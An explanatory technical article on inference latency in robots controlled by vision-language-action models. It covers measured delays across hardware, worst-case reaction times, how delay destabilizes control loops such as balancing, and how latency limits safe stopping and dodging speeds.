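# Inference latency as a safety constraint for robots controlled by foundation models

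## What is inference latency in a robot, and how large is it?

Inference latency is the time a robot's control model takes to turn an observation, usually a few camera images, into actions ready to execute. In robots that run on large neural networks, it is commonly tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and with some models it reaches several seconds. The robot and the people around it keep moving during this time, so each action is based on an outdated observation.

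Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a mug. Just after the camera captures an image and the model starts to compute, a person slides the mug aside and leaves a hand where the mug was. The image does not show the hand, so the arm keeps moving toward the old spot until actions from a newer image arrive. The same delay in a chatbot would be a nuisance at most. *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, contrasts an annoyed chatbot user with someone who gets hot coffee in the lap.

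### From image to action chunk

The models discussed here are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that take camera images and an instruction ("put the cup in the sink") and output robot movements. Most recent ones have two parts. A vision-language backbone encodes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, turns that encoding into movements. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them over several passes, called denoising steps (commonly ten), until they form a usable sequence of movements. Other designs produce the movement one token at a time, the way a chatbot produces text.

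One run of the model yields an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. Physical Intelligence's models output 50 actions at once, enough for one second of motion. The robot carries out one action per control step, a fixed interval that lasts 20 ms at 50 Hz. The execution horizon is the number of actions it carries out before switching to a newer chunk, often fewer than the chunk contains. Predicting many actions together keeps the motion consistent, while a short horizon lets the robot respond to new observations sooner (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *VLALagBench*).

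Under synchronous execution, the robot pauses while the model computes. Physical Intelligence ran its π0 and π0.5 models this way at first, so the arm started each chunk of actions from rest. Under asynchronous execution, the robot keeps executing earlier actions during the computation. When the new chunk arrives, the robot skips the chunk's first few actions because the time to execute them has passed.

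Latency is different from the rate at which commands reach the motors, so a robot's motion may look smooth even when it is acting on old camera views. In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a garment-folding robot that received 50 commands a second but only two new chunks of commands a second. Each camera view therefore supplied half a second of commands, and by the time the last of them ran, the view was more than half a second old.

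Action throughput, the number of actions a model produces per second, can also improve much more than latency does. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, cite a redesign of OpenVLA that cut latency by a factor of about three, from 240 to 73 ms. Throughput rose by a factor of 26, from 4.2 to 109.7 actions per second, mostly because each run of the model now produced several actions. Someone who saw only the throughput figures would badly overestimate how quickly the robot reacts.

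Both latency and the update rate, meaning how often a new model run begins, affect the outcome. *RAVEL* (2026) varied the age of the images and the interval between updates separately in a simulator, on tasks with moving objects. The success rate fell from 46.9% to 31.1% when the images went from two to eight control steps old, and to 38.2% when the images stayed fresh but the interval between updates grew by the same amount.

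Latency also varies from one run to the next, which is called jitter. Average latency doesn't show this variation, and safety depends on the slow runs.

### One image on its way through the robot

The model accounts for only part of the delay. Wu and colleagues measured the rest on a physical robot, which swung its joints gently back and forth next to a screen showing a running clock while one camera filmed both. They then compared the clock in the picture, the camera's own timestamps and the joint commands to work out the delay at each stage.

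The camera timestamped each image 17.7 ms after the moment it showed, and the image reached the computer 32.8 ms later. Inference with π0.5 on an RTX 4090 D graphics card took 61.6 ms on average. The arm then followed each command 15.3 ms after the computer sent it. These four delays add up to about 127 ms, of which inference accounts for slightly less than half. The robot's joint readings also arrived 26.4 ms late, so they described a different moment from the images.

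That sum leaves out image preparation, network transfer and waiting in queues. Physical Intelligence published figures for some of these delays on a mobile robot whose model ran on a separate machine. The model took 97 ms, the network 21 ms, resizing images 11 ms and everything else 9.7 ms, for a total of 139 ms. The total was 108 ms for a static robot with the same model.

The fixed delays also limit how much a faster model can reduce the total delay. Wu and colleagues cut the model's time from 61.6 to 22.0 ms by reducing the denoising steps from ten to two. The total delay from scene to motion falls from about 127 to 88 ms, so a model 2.8 times as fast makes the whole path only about 1.4 times as fast.

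### How long current models take

*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) puts typical inference latency at tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and recent measurements mostly agree. Latency depends heavily on the hardware. Researchers usually develop VLAs on desktop graphics cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, but a mobile robot is more likely to carry a low-power board such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin or the newer Jetson Thor.

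*Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed π0 on both kinds of hardware. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports desktop measurements for π0.5, and *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) reports Jetson measurements. The workstation figure below for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 comes from *VLA-ULAP* (2026). The widest survey is *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which ran 18 open models on a Jetson Thor with optional optimizations switched off.

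| Model | Hardware | Inference latency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | RTX 4090 (desktop) | 102 ms | Zhou and colleagues |
| π0 | Jetson Thor | 246 ms | Zhou and colleagues |
| π0 | Jetson Orin | 921 ms | Zhou and colleagues |
| π0.5 | RTX 4090 (desktop) | 80 ms | Lu and colleagues |
| π0.5 | RTX 4060 (cheaper desktop) | 303 ms | Lu and colleagues |
| π0.5 | Jetson Thor | 127 ms | *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* |
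| π0.5 | Jetson Orin | 297 ms | *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* |
| GR00T N1.7 | Jetson Thor | 101 ms | *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* |
| GR00T N1.7 | RTX A6000 (workstation) | 289 ms | *VLA-ULAP* |
| X-VLA | Jetson Thor | 77 ms | Xu and colleagues |
| VLA-0 | Jetson Thor | 6.3 s | Xu and colleagues |

Rows from different studies are only roughly comparable. GR00T N1.7 looks almost three times slower on a 300-watt workstation card than on a robot board, which probably reflects differences in software and settings more than in the chips. The studies also timed different parts of the process. Lu and colleagues included network transfer and data preparation, while the π0.5 figures for the Jetson boards cover only GPU time. A latency figure means little unless it is reported with the hardware, the software, and the start and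 end points of the measurement.

Xu and colleagues also checked which models could keep up with a simulated robot that takes 20 actions a second. Only 10 of 19 configurations did so on the Jetson. Passing this test doesn't show that a model can react quickly, because a model that produces a long chunk of actions in each run can pass even if its runs are slow. Each run of π0.5 took 4.4 times as long as a run of the smaller VLA-Adapter, but π0.5 needed less time per action.

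### What sets the latency

Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, built a calculator, VLA-Perf, that estimates the best latency a given model could reach on given hardware. It treats a model as a series of operations. For each operation the chip has to do some arithmetic and fetch some data from memory, and the slower of the two sets the time:

*time = max(calculations ÷ calculations per second, bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)*

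The total latency is the sum of the times for all operations, plus any network transfer. For π0, VLA-Perf gives 52.6 ms on a Jetson Thor, 31.1 ms on an RTX 4090 and 3.2 ms on a B100, a datacenter chip. Memory bandwidth explains much of the difference, because the action expert does little arithmetic per byte and reloads its weights at every denoising step. The Thor moves about 270 gigabytes a second, compared with 1,008 for the RTX 4090 and 8,000 for the B100.

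Real systems have higher latency than these lower bounds. A carefully tuned version of π0 reached 73–83% of the predicted speed on an RTX 4090. Zhou and colleagues measured 246 ms on a Thor, nearly five times the modelled figure, which suggests that software causes much of today's latency on robot boards.

Within one design, latency grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. VLA-Perf puts a version of π0 enlarged to 9 billion parameters at about four runs a second on a Thor, and one enlarged to 17 billion at two. Across the different designs that Xu and colleagues timed, however, parameter count explained at most 15% of the variance in latency, because the number of passes that have to happen one after another matters much more. VLA-0 takes 6.3 seconds because it writes out its actions as 208 tokens at about 30 ms each. GR00T N1.7 has a similar number of parameters but runs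 53 times faster.

A robot can also send its images to a more powerful computer elsewhere. VLA-Perf estimates a latency for π0 on a B100 of 8 ms over the latest Wi-Fi, 28 ms over 5G, 73 ms over 4G, and 273 ms over 4G to a distant datacenter. With overlapping requests, the distant datacenter could still deliver 50 new action chunks a second, but each would be based on images at least 273 ms old when it arrived. The estimates assume a constant network delay, so they leave out the jitter and dropouts of a real wireless link.

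Power and heat limit how fast a robot's onboard computer can be. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) reports a median inference latency of 225 ms for a rover-docking model on a 575-watt desktop GPU. The theoretical minimum for the same model on a 130-watt Jetson Thor is 340 ms.

Latency can increase during a shift as the processor heats up. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Raspberry Pi running a vision-language model on its main processor began to overheat after 14 to 17 minutes, and its output rate fell by about 24%. A Jetson's temperature levelled off below 65 °C. *ThermE* (2026) ran a language model on a Jetson AGX Orin in surroundings of 48 °C, and the board's built-in protection cut its clock speed in stages. Neither experiment used a VLA, but robots carry similar processors. Latency measured in the first few minutes may therefore underestimate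 latency later in the day.

### What speed-up work achieves

On a Jetson Thor, Xu and colleagues made π0.5 7.2 times faster in three stages: compiling the code (2.5 times), using a specialized runtime (1.8 times) and lowering numerical precision (1.6 times). The same treatment made GR00T N1.7 only 2.6 times faster, and the best-performing runtime supports only those two of the 18 models. *EagleVLA* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 14.7-fold gain in control frequency over unoptimized code on the weaker Jetson Orin, but latency does not necessarily fall by the same factor.

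Another approach is to give the model less to process. One method that keeps only 16 visual tokens per image cut π0.5's latency from 297 to 152 ms on an Orin and lowered its average success rate in simulation from 96.5% to 95.3%. Lu and colleagues send the first action of a chunk as soon as it is ready and refine the others afterwards. On an RTX 4060, this cut the wait for X-VLA's first action from 400 to 129 ms, but π0.5's only from 303 to 239 ms.

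Faster inference can reduce accuracy. When Wu and colleagues combined two-step denoising with two ways of joining successive chunks, successful garment folds out of 30 fell from 29 to 26 with one method and from 23 to 21 with the other. With so few trials, chance could explain either drop. Some optimizations even slow inference. Gao and colleagues report that an 8-bit version of OpenVLA ran slower than the original because of conversion overhead, and it succeeded less often on a real robot.

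Larger models may push latency back up. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model with no robot-specific tuning, directed a simulated robot and completed 22.5% of 42 tasks, against 6.9% for π0.5. The paper lists latency as one of the drawbacks. If larger models keep doing better at tasks, developers may well use faster hardware to run them rather than to reduce latency. Physical Intelligence expects latencies to rise for this reason among others.

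### Action age and worst-case reaction time

The time a robot takes to react is what matters to a person nearby, and it can be several times the inference latency. It depends partly on action age, which is the time between an observation and the execution of an action based on it. With a latency of 100 ms and a control step of 20 ms, the first usable action in a chunk is 100 ms old when the robot executes it. The next is 120 ms old, the one after that is 140 ms old, and so on until a new chunk takes over.

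Suppose the robot runs asynchronously and starts a new model run every *s* control steps, each run taking *d* steps, with *s* at least as large as *d*. The model takes in an observation at step 0. A hand enters the scene immediately afterwards. The run already under way cannot take the hand into account, and the next observation comes at step *s*. The actions computed from it are ready *d* steps later. So:

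*worst-case reaction time = (s + d) × control step*

At 50 Hz, with *s* = 25 and *d* = 5, the worst-case reaction time is 30 steps of 20 ms, or 600 ms, although the model needs only 100 ms. An interval of 25 actions is realistic, since Gao and colleagues note that π0 replans after 25 actions at 50 Hz. The robot reacts after 100 ms to an event just before an observation, and after 350 ms on average if events fall at random moments. Under synchronous execution, each cycle also includes the pause for inference, so the worst case grows to *s* + 2*d* steps, or 700 ms.

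In this example, doubling the model's speed would cut the worst case by only 40 ms, to 560 ms, because *d* drops from five steps to two and a half, which rounds up to three. Starting a new run as soon as the last one ends (*s* = *d* = 5) cuts it to 200 ms without a faster model. This requires five times as many model runs and more frequent switches between chunks that may not fit together, a problem that real-time chunking and similar methods address.

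Asynchronous execution removes the robot's pauses but does not by itself make its view fresher. Wen and colleagues calculate that the average action age is the same in both modes if the robot carries out the same number of actions from each chunk. In the example above, that age is 17 steps, or 340 ms.

The formula assumes that every run finishes on time. If one run takes 15 steps instead of five, the 600 ms becomes 800 ms. If a run fails, the robot must wait for the observation at step 50 and can react at step 55, after 1.1 seconds. A 50-action chunk would have run out by then, leaving the robot with no planned action for the last five steps. The camera and motor delays that Wu and colleagues measured add about another 66 ms.

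### Why the delay is a safety constraint

Developers usually report latency as a performance figure, where lower is better and a slightly high value somewhat reduces task success. As a safety constraint, latency must stay within a deadline set by the physical situation. A mobile robot has to stop within the free space ahead of it, and an arm has to correct an unexpected contact before the force becomes harmful. Gao and colleagues express this requirement as a limit on the probability that the full delay from sensor to motor exceeds the deadline under the load the robot will actually face. Neither an average latency nor a fast demonstration can show that a system meets this requirement.

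The deadline changes with speed, distance and surroundings, so no single latency figure makes a VLA safe. A worst-case latency of 600 ms may be harmless for an arm folding towels behind a fence. The same system may be too slow once someone can reach into the arm's path, and it may be safe again if the arm moves slowly enough.

A late action is also different from a wrong one. A late action would have suited the scene in the image, but the scene has since changed. A wrong action would be unsuitable even with no delay, for instance because the model mistook a hand for part of the mug. Faster computing helps only with late actions. Tests in which only the robot moves can reveal wrong actions but not late ones because, as Wen and colleagues point out, extra latency there only makes the task take longer. Late and wrong actions can look the same to an observer. A gripper may close on empty air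 because the position it used was out of date, the grasp was badly chosen, or the command arrived late. Telling these causes apart requires a log that links each executed action to the time of the image it was based on.

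## When does a delay make a control loop unstable?

A robot using feedback measures how far it is from its target, moves to reduce the difference, and measures again. The loop is unstable if these corrections make the error grow. Delay can make an otherwise stable loop unstable, because a correction based on an old measurement may push the robot the wrong way by the time it takes effect.

Suppose a gripper is 10 cm to the right of its target, and the controller sets a speed of 5 cm per second for every centimetre of error, so the gripper starts moving left at 50 cm per second. If the controller's measurements are 100 ms old, the gripper overshoots by about 4 mm and settles. If they are 400 ms old, the gripper passes the target after 0.2 seconds, still at full speed because the controller is responding to the original 10 cm error. It turns around 15 cm too far left, then swings back to 21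 cm too far right, and the swings keep growing.

### The simplest case

The gripper follows the equation

*x′(t) = −k · x(t − T)*

where *x* is the error, *x′* is its rate of change, *T* is the delay and *k* is the gain, meaning the strength of the correction (5 per second here). With no delay, the error shrinks smoothly to zero. As the delay grows, the loop can pass from shrinking errors to growing ones only through a borderline case in which the error swings back and forth at constant size. So it is enough to find the shortest delay that allows a constant swing.

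Let the error be *x = sin(ωt)*, where *ω* is the frequency of the swing in radians per second. The left side of the equation becomes *ω cos(ωt)* and the right side becomes *−k sin(ωt − ωT)*. The two sides match when *ω = k* and *ωT = π/2*, a quarter of a cycle. The loop is therefore stable only if

*kT < π/2 ≈ 1.57*

With *k* = 5 per second, the loop is stable only if the delay stays below about 0.31 seconds. Niculescu, Boussaada and colleagues credit Hayes with the first complete stability analysis of such equations, in 1950 (*Stability, Delays and Multiple Characteristic Roots in Dynamical Systems*, 2021).

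A robot near this limit would still swing many times before settling. An error can shrink smoothly, as *x = e^(−rt)*, only if *r = k · e^(rT)*. This equation has a solution only when *kT* is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, so swinging starts above that value. At that value *r* equals 1/*T*, the fastest long-run decay rate this kind of controller can achieve. A robot with a 600 ms delay therefore needs roughly six times as long to remove an error as one with a 100 ms delay, even if its motors are equally fast.

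| Delay | Highest stable gain | Highest gain without swinging |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 15.7 per second | 3.7 per second |
| 300 ms | 5.2 per second | 1.2 per second |
| 600 ms | 2.6 per second | 0.6 per second |

A longer delay requires gentler corrections to keep the loop stable, but gentler corrections make the robot slower to respond to a push or a moving target. Human operators face the same trade-off and tend to slow down when their video feed lags.

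### Phase loss and delay margin

Most control loops are more complicated than the gripper's, so engineers look at how a delay affects oscillations of different frequencies. A 100 ms delay is a tenth of a cycle for an oscillation at 1 Hz but half a cycle at 5 Hz. This shift, called the phase loss, equals *ωT* in radians. A correction that lags by an extra half cycle pushes in the same direction as the error.

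The lag matters most at the crossover frequency, where an oscillation comes back from one trip around the loop at its original size. The phase margin is the extra phase loss the loop can take at that frequency before it becomes unstable. Dividing it by the crossover frequency gives the delay margin, the largest additional delay the loop can take:

*delay margin = phase margin ÷ crossover frequency*

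For the gripper, the crossover frequency is *k*. Its position lags a quarter cycle behind its speed, which leaves a phase margin of another quarter cycle, or π/2. Dividing this by *k* = 5 gives a delay margin of 0.31 seconds, the same as before. If a loop has several crossover frequencies, its delay margin is the smallest of the values calculated at each one.

The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) recommends a delay margin of at least one control step. That is 20 ms at 50 Hz, much less than the latency of most VLAs. A controller that meets this minimum may still fail when a VLA supplies its measurements.

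Some control loops remain stable however long the delay is. For example, if a heavily damped spring already pulls an arm back to rest, and the delayed corrections are weaker than the spring, they cannot make the error grow without limit, though they may arrive too late to be useful.

### A lane-keeping test

*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) tested the effect of delay on a simulated car. The car sent video to a remote computer, where an automatic controller found the lane markings and sent steering commands back. The system had no human driver or learned model. The car made 30 runs under each of six delay settings, with a target speed of 30 km/h, on routes with straights, sharp turns and long curves.

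The system already had a delay of about 62 ms for video and 9 ms for commands. The totals below include the measured delays in both directions but not the controller's computing time or the car's response.

| Added video delay | Added command delay | Approximate total delay | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 ms | 71 ms | 100% |
| 75 ms | 0 ms | 145 ms | 93% |
| 150 ms | 0 ms | 220 ms | 50% |
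| 225 ms | 0 ms | 296 ms | 37% |
| 150 ms | 75 ms | 294 ms | 30% |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | 395 ms | 10% |

Khalil and Kwon place the collapse in performance between 150 and 225 ms of one-way video delay. The completion rates they report fall most steeply slightly earlier, between 136 and 211 ms of measured video delay (75 to 150 ms of added delay). Failures began in the bends. At longer delays the car steered back and forth in growing swings, as expected when a loop's delay exceeds its delay margin.

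The settings with total delays of 294 and 296 ms produced similar completion rates, although one had much more of its delay on the command side. This fits the theory that a delay before the controller affects stability as much as an equal delay after it. A delay in a robot's camera or network therefore reduces the stability margin as much as an equal delay in its model.

The exact threshold applies only to this controller. Khalil and Kwon kept its settings fixed, and gentler steering might have tolerated more delay but made the vehicle cut corners on turns. They used constant delays with no lost data, in a simulator without other traffic. The 30 runs per setting were five repeats of six routes, three of which were sections of the other three, so they covered fewer situations than 30 different routes would have.

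### Bodies that fall over

A balancing robot falls without corrections, unlike a gripper, which stays where it is. The balancing robot can therefore tolerate only a limited delay, however gentle its corrections are. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) shows that even in a one-variable system, if the error grows by itself, no proportional correction works beyond a certain delay.

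The standard model of a balancing body is an inverted pendulum, a mass on a light rod above a pivot. For small angles, gravity accelerates the lean *θ* in proportion to its size, so *θ″ = aθ*. Here *a* equals *g/l*, the acceleration due to gravity divided by the height of the mass. Now add a controller that responds to the lean with strength *p* and to its speed with strength *d*, using measurements that are *T* seconds old:

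*θ″(t) = a · θ(t) − p · θ(t − T) − d · θ′(t − T)*

The position gain *p* must be larger than *a*, because otherwise gravity beats the correction even when the body leans without moving. There is also an upper limit, where the body sways at constant size. Substituting *θ = sin(ωt)* gives the gains at that border:

*p = (a + ω²) · cos(ωT)* and *d · ω = (a + ω²) · sin(ωT)*

For a slow sway, *cos(ωT)* is approximately *1 − ω²T²/2*, so

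*p ≈ a + ω² · (1 − aT²/2)*

Workable gains lie between *a* and this border. They exist only if the term in brackets is positive, which requires

*T < √(2/a)*

With the mass 0.9 m above the pivot, roughly as in a standing adult, *a* is 10.9 and the critical delay is about 0.43 seconds. With the mass at 0.3 m, it is 0.25 seconds, because a short body falls faster. *Virtual stick balancing* gives the same limit in a form that doesn't require knowing the mass or height. The critical delay is the time the body takes to complete one full swing when hung upside down from its pivot, divided by about 4.4.

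The range of workable gains becomes very narrow well before the delay reaches its critical value. *Bifurcation Analysis of Systems with Delays* (Krauskopf and Sieber, 2020) maps the workable combinations of *p* and *d* for a pendulum on a cart. *Dynamics of Simple Balancing Models with State Dependent Switching Control* (Simpson, Kuske and Li, 2018) describes this region as roughly D-shaped and shrinking to a point as the delay approaches the critical value. For the 0.9 m body, the border formula allows *p* to reach about 5.5 times its minimum at a delay of 100 ms. At 300 ms, *p* can exceed its minimum by only 15%, so a small error in the estimate of the robot's weight could make the robot fall.

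Sensor noise and limited motor strength reduce the tolerable delay further. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) shows that, whatever the controller, the loop must amplify measurement noise at some frequency by at least *e^(√a · T)*. This factor is 1.4 for the 0.9 m body at 100 ms, 2.7 at 300 ms and 4.1 at the critical delay. A fall grows by the same factor before the first correction arrives. If the ankles can recover from a lean of at most 6°, a robot with a 300 ms delay must detect a fall while the lean is still about 2°.

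Rasman, Forbes and colleagues (2021) tested how people balance with added delay in *Learning to stand with unexpected sensorimotor delays*. They strapped volunteers to a motorized backboard that moved in response to the force at their feet, as a free-standing body would, then added delay to the 100–160 ms already present in human balance control. With 200 ms or more of added delay, all 13 participants in the first experiment leaned past the permitted limit at least once a minute. In earlier models of standing, the critical delay was about 300–340 ms.

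Training partly overcame this limit. Another 16 people practised with 400 ms of added delay for 100 minutes over five days, and the share of time they stayed within the permitted lean rose from 64% to 97%. Their total delay was 500–560 ms, above the formula's limit of 430 ms. The formula covers only controllers that respond continuously to the latest delayed measurement, and the brain may instead predict the body's motion or correct it intermittently. Simpson and colleagues note that switching a controller on and off can stabilize simple pendulum models at long delays. The variance in the participants' sway speed was still about 38 times higher than normal, and the backboard caught them whenever they leaned too far.

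A VLA should not be the only thing keeping a humanoid robot upright. The worst-case reaction time of 600 ms calculated earlier for a 100 ms model is longer than the critical delay. Even a robot that never waits for a new image would take more than 300 ms to react with π0 on a Jetson Thor, including camera and motor delays. A humanoid can take a step to recover, which the fixed-pivot model leaves out, but it has to place its foot in time. The balance loop therefore needs its own fast sensors and controller, and it must keep running when the model stops, because a humanoid that cuts its motors will fall.

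### Acting on a forecast

The robot can compensate for a known delay by acting on a forecast of its state at the moment the command will take effect, a method called predictor feedback. Suppose the gripper is 10 cm from its target, and commands already sent will move it 6 cm closer. A controller that uses only the latest measurement corrects for the full 10 cm and overshoots, while one with a predictor corrects for only the remaining 4 cm. If the forecast is exact, the limit on *kT* no longer applies, and the gripper behaves as it would without a delay, except that each movement starts *T* seconds late.

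The best-known version is the Smith predictor, which dates from 1957. It runs two simulations of the robot alongside the real one, one with the delay and one without. The controller receives

*measured output − delayed simulation + undelayed simulation*

If the simulation is accurate, its delayed output cancels the measured output, and the controller works with the undelayed simulation alone. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, Wafi (2026) trained a controller without any delay and then ran it with this kind of predictor around it.

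A predictor restores stability but does not shorten the reaction time. It can forecast the effect of the robot's own commands, but it cannot account for a hand that entered the scene after the last image. An unexpected push also goes uncorrected for the full delay. Safety filters based on control barrier functions have the same limitation when they rely on a forecast.

If the simulated robot differs from the real one, perhaps because the gripper holds something heavy, the two outputs no longer cancel, and the difference goes back into the controller as a false error. A wrong estimate of the delay has the same effect, and it matters more when the corrections are strong. For machines that are stable by themselves, Wafi derives a limit on the error in the delay estimate that guarantees stability. By the same calculation, the gripper is guaranteed to be stable if the error in the delay estimate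 is less than 1/*k*.

Suppose a predictor tuned for a 300 ms delay lets the gripper use a gain of 20 per second, almost four times the highest stable gain without the predictor. Stability then depends on the error in the delay estimate rather than on the length of the delay, and the guarantee covers errors of up to 50 ms. If the true delay is 400 ms, the gripper oscillates with growing amplitude.

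The classical Smith predictor does not work for a robot that has to balance. Its internal simulation cancels the falling motion in its calculations, but the real body continues to fall. *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (2022) lists this among the predictor's basic limitations. Predictors that restart their forecast from the measured state avoid this problem, but any error in the measured lean still grows by a factor of *e^(√a · T)* during the forecast.

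### Why jitter matters

Jitter changes the delay that a predictor has to match. *Control compensation based on upper bound delay in networked control systems* notes that the Smith predictor suits constant delays and may perform worse when they vary. The paper bases its delay estimate on the longest expected delay instead. A robot can also hold early results until a fixed deadline, which makes the delay constant but makes every action as late as the slowest one.

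Varying delays can destabilize a control loop even if each delay would be safe if it were constant. Schwarzmann and Lunze (2026), in *Robust Control Design for LTI Systems with Sampling-Time Jitter*, studied a controller whose updates came too early or too late. The loop was stable when every interval was 15% too long or every interval was 15% too short, but the error grew without limit when long and short intervals alternated.

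A control loop that is stable at each fixed timing can become unstable when the timing varies, because a stable loop may briefly enlarge some errors before it shrinks them. If the timing changes at the wrong moment, the loop may repeat the enlarging part and never reach the shrinking part. A developer who tests a robot only at its shortest and longest latency could therefore miss an instability. Schwarzmann and Lunze varied the interval between updates rather than the latency of a model, but jitter in that latency creates the same kind of problem. They designed controllers that remained stable for every pattern of intervals within the permitted range, though the one that handled jitter best performed somewhat worse when the timing was perfect.

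### Which loops contain the model?

Whether these limits apply to a VLA depends on what its actions control. Many robot arms receive target positions for their joints. A local controller at each joint compares the target with the joint's measured position, often hundreds of times a second or more, and drives the motor. The camera and the VLA are not part of this loop, so their delay does not reduce its delay margin. If the VLA's output is late, the joints continue toward the targets they already have.

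A model that corrects the robot's position from camera images still forms an outer loop. Suppose the camera shows the gripper 2 cm to the left of a mug, and the model commands a move 2 cm to the right. If the next image was taken before that movement, the model may repeat the command, and the gripper overshoots as in the simplest case. The risk is smaller if the model outputs the mug's absolute position as the target, because repeating that target does not add another movement. Action chunking also helps, because the model plans a whole movement from one image, but a new chunk can still repeat a correction that the arm made while the model was computing.

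*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some direct evidence from a real robot. Its control model was much smaller than a VLA and chose an action ten times a second. The robot moved smoothly with a total delay of about 40 ms, of which inference took 5 ms. When the researchers raised the inference time to 60 ms, the robot became visibly shaky and performed much worse. This could be classical instability, or the model may have responded badly to unfamiliar situations because it had never trained with varying delays. The paper does not establish which explanation is correct and gives no success rates for the comparison.

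Nobody can yet compute a large model's delay margin from its weights. Wafi's formulas are exact for linear controllers but only approximate for neural networks, and only near a steady state. Wafi also gives a test that applies directly to a neural network if there is a known limit on how sharply its output can change. Passing the test proves stability under any constant delay, but the test works only for machines that would come to rest without control, and many stable systems fail it. In practice, developers have to find the margin by adding delay in small steps until the robot starts to oscillate, and repeat this with different loads, speeds and patterns of jitter.

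A sudden drop in performance during such a test does not prove that the loop is unstable. *DynamicVLA* (2026) describes a robot model that produced 20 actions per run and had a latency of about six control steps. Its success rate held up until the extra delay reached about four steps. With longer delays, the robot ran out of stored actions before the next ones arrived and had to wait, so the drop came from an empty buffer rather than growing oscillations.

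For an arm with local joint controllers, an outdated plan is therefore a more common danger than instability. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) describes how a robot may pause or repeat old actions when inference takes too long. Both can happen while the joints are stable. In the earlier mug example, the arm could follow its path smoothly and to the millimetre and still hit the person's hand.

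## How much distance and force does a delay cost?

A robot that reacts late travels further before it stops, and if it is already touching someone, it may press harder. At 1 m/s, a 400 ms delay adds 40 cm to the robot's path. A person walking toward it covers another 64 cm in that time.

### Stopping in front of an obstacle

Suppose a mobile robot is moving at speed *v* when an obstacle comes into view. During the delay *L* it carries on at the same speed and covers a distance of *vL*. It then brakes with a steady deceleration *a*, which takes a further *v²/(2a)*:

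*stopping distance = vL + v²/(2a)*

The delay here is the worst-case reaction time plus the camera and motor delays. The robot stops in time if its stopping distance is no longer than its sensing range *R*, the distance at which it can first detect the obstacle. Setting the two equal and solving for *v* gives the highest safe speed:

*v = √((aL)² + 2aR) − aL*

For a robot that can see 2 m ahead and brakes at 2 m/s², the formula gives these values:

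| Delay | Highest safe speed | Distance covered before braking starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 2.83 m/s | 0 m |
| 100 ms | 2.64 m/s | 0.26 m |
| 400 ms | 2.14 m/s | 0.86 m |
| 600 ms | 1.87 m/s | 1.12 m |
| 1 s | 1.46 m/s | 1.46 m |

Stronger brakes raise the safe speed, but a delay then reduces it by a larger percentage. If the same robot could brake at 8 m/s², its safe speed would be 5.66 m/s with no delay and 3.30 m/s with a 400 ms delay, a loss of 42%, compared with 24% for the weaker brakes. However hard it brakes, the robot cannot safely exceed *R/L*, which is 5 m/s with this delay, because it would reach the obstacle before it began to slow down.

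Drone researchers have used this formula for years to decide how much computing power a drone needs. In *MAVBench* (2019), a set of test tasks for small drones, a simulated drone's safe speed falls from 8.83 to 1.57 m/s as its response time grows from zero to four seconds. *Roofline Model for UAVs* (Krishnan, Wan and colleagues, 2021) looks for the point where faster computing stops helping. Its example drone, which can see 10 m ahead and brake at 50 m/s², can fly safely at roughly 10 m/s if it makes one decision a second and 30 m/s if it makes 100. By the formula, making 10,000 decisions a second would add less than 2% to that speed.

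Krishnan and colleagues use the time between decisions as the delay, which overestimates the safe speed if the latency is longer. With a decision every 10 ms but a latency of 200 ms, the safe speed would be about 23 m/s instead of 31 m/s.

### Swerving instead of braking

A drone flying through a forest would make little progress if it stopped at every tree. *How Fast Is Too Fast?* (2019) therefore analyses a drone that keeps its forward speed and dodges sideways. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, give the speed limit from that analysis as

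*v = R / (L + 2√(r/a))*

where *r* is how far the drone must move sideways and *a* is its sideways acceleration. The term *2√(r/a)* is the time it needs to move over and stop drifting. With a range of 2 m, a sideways distance of 0.8 m and an acceleration of 10 m/s², this takes 566 ms.

The choice of camera then makes little difference to the maximum speed. An ordinary camera with a latency of 26 ms allows 3.38 m/s. An event camera, which reports changes in brightness instead of whole images, has a latency of 7 ms and allows 3.49 m/s. A delay of 400 ms, which is realistic for a VLA, would reduce the maximum to 2.07 m/s.

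Mandaokar and Rinner also built a drone that uses radar to dodge thrown balls. Processing one radar frame took about 14 ms, but the drone needed 75 ms from first detecting a ball to issuing the dodge command, mostly because it tracked the ball for several frames before deciding. The dodge then took 330 ms. They conclude that detection range, accurate speed estimates and agility matter more than sensing latency.

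That conclusion holds for a drone whose delay is less than a quarter of its manoeuvre time, but not for a robot that waits for a VLA. By the paper's formula for moving obstacles, each extra metre of detection range lets the drone avoid objects approaching about 2.5 m/s faster. With a delay of 600 ms, the gain would be only 1.1 m/s per metre.

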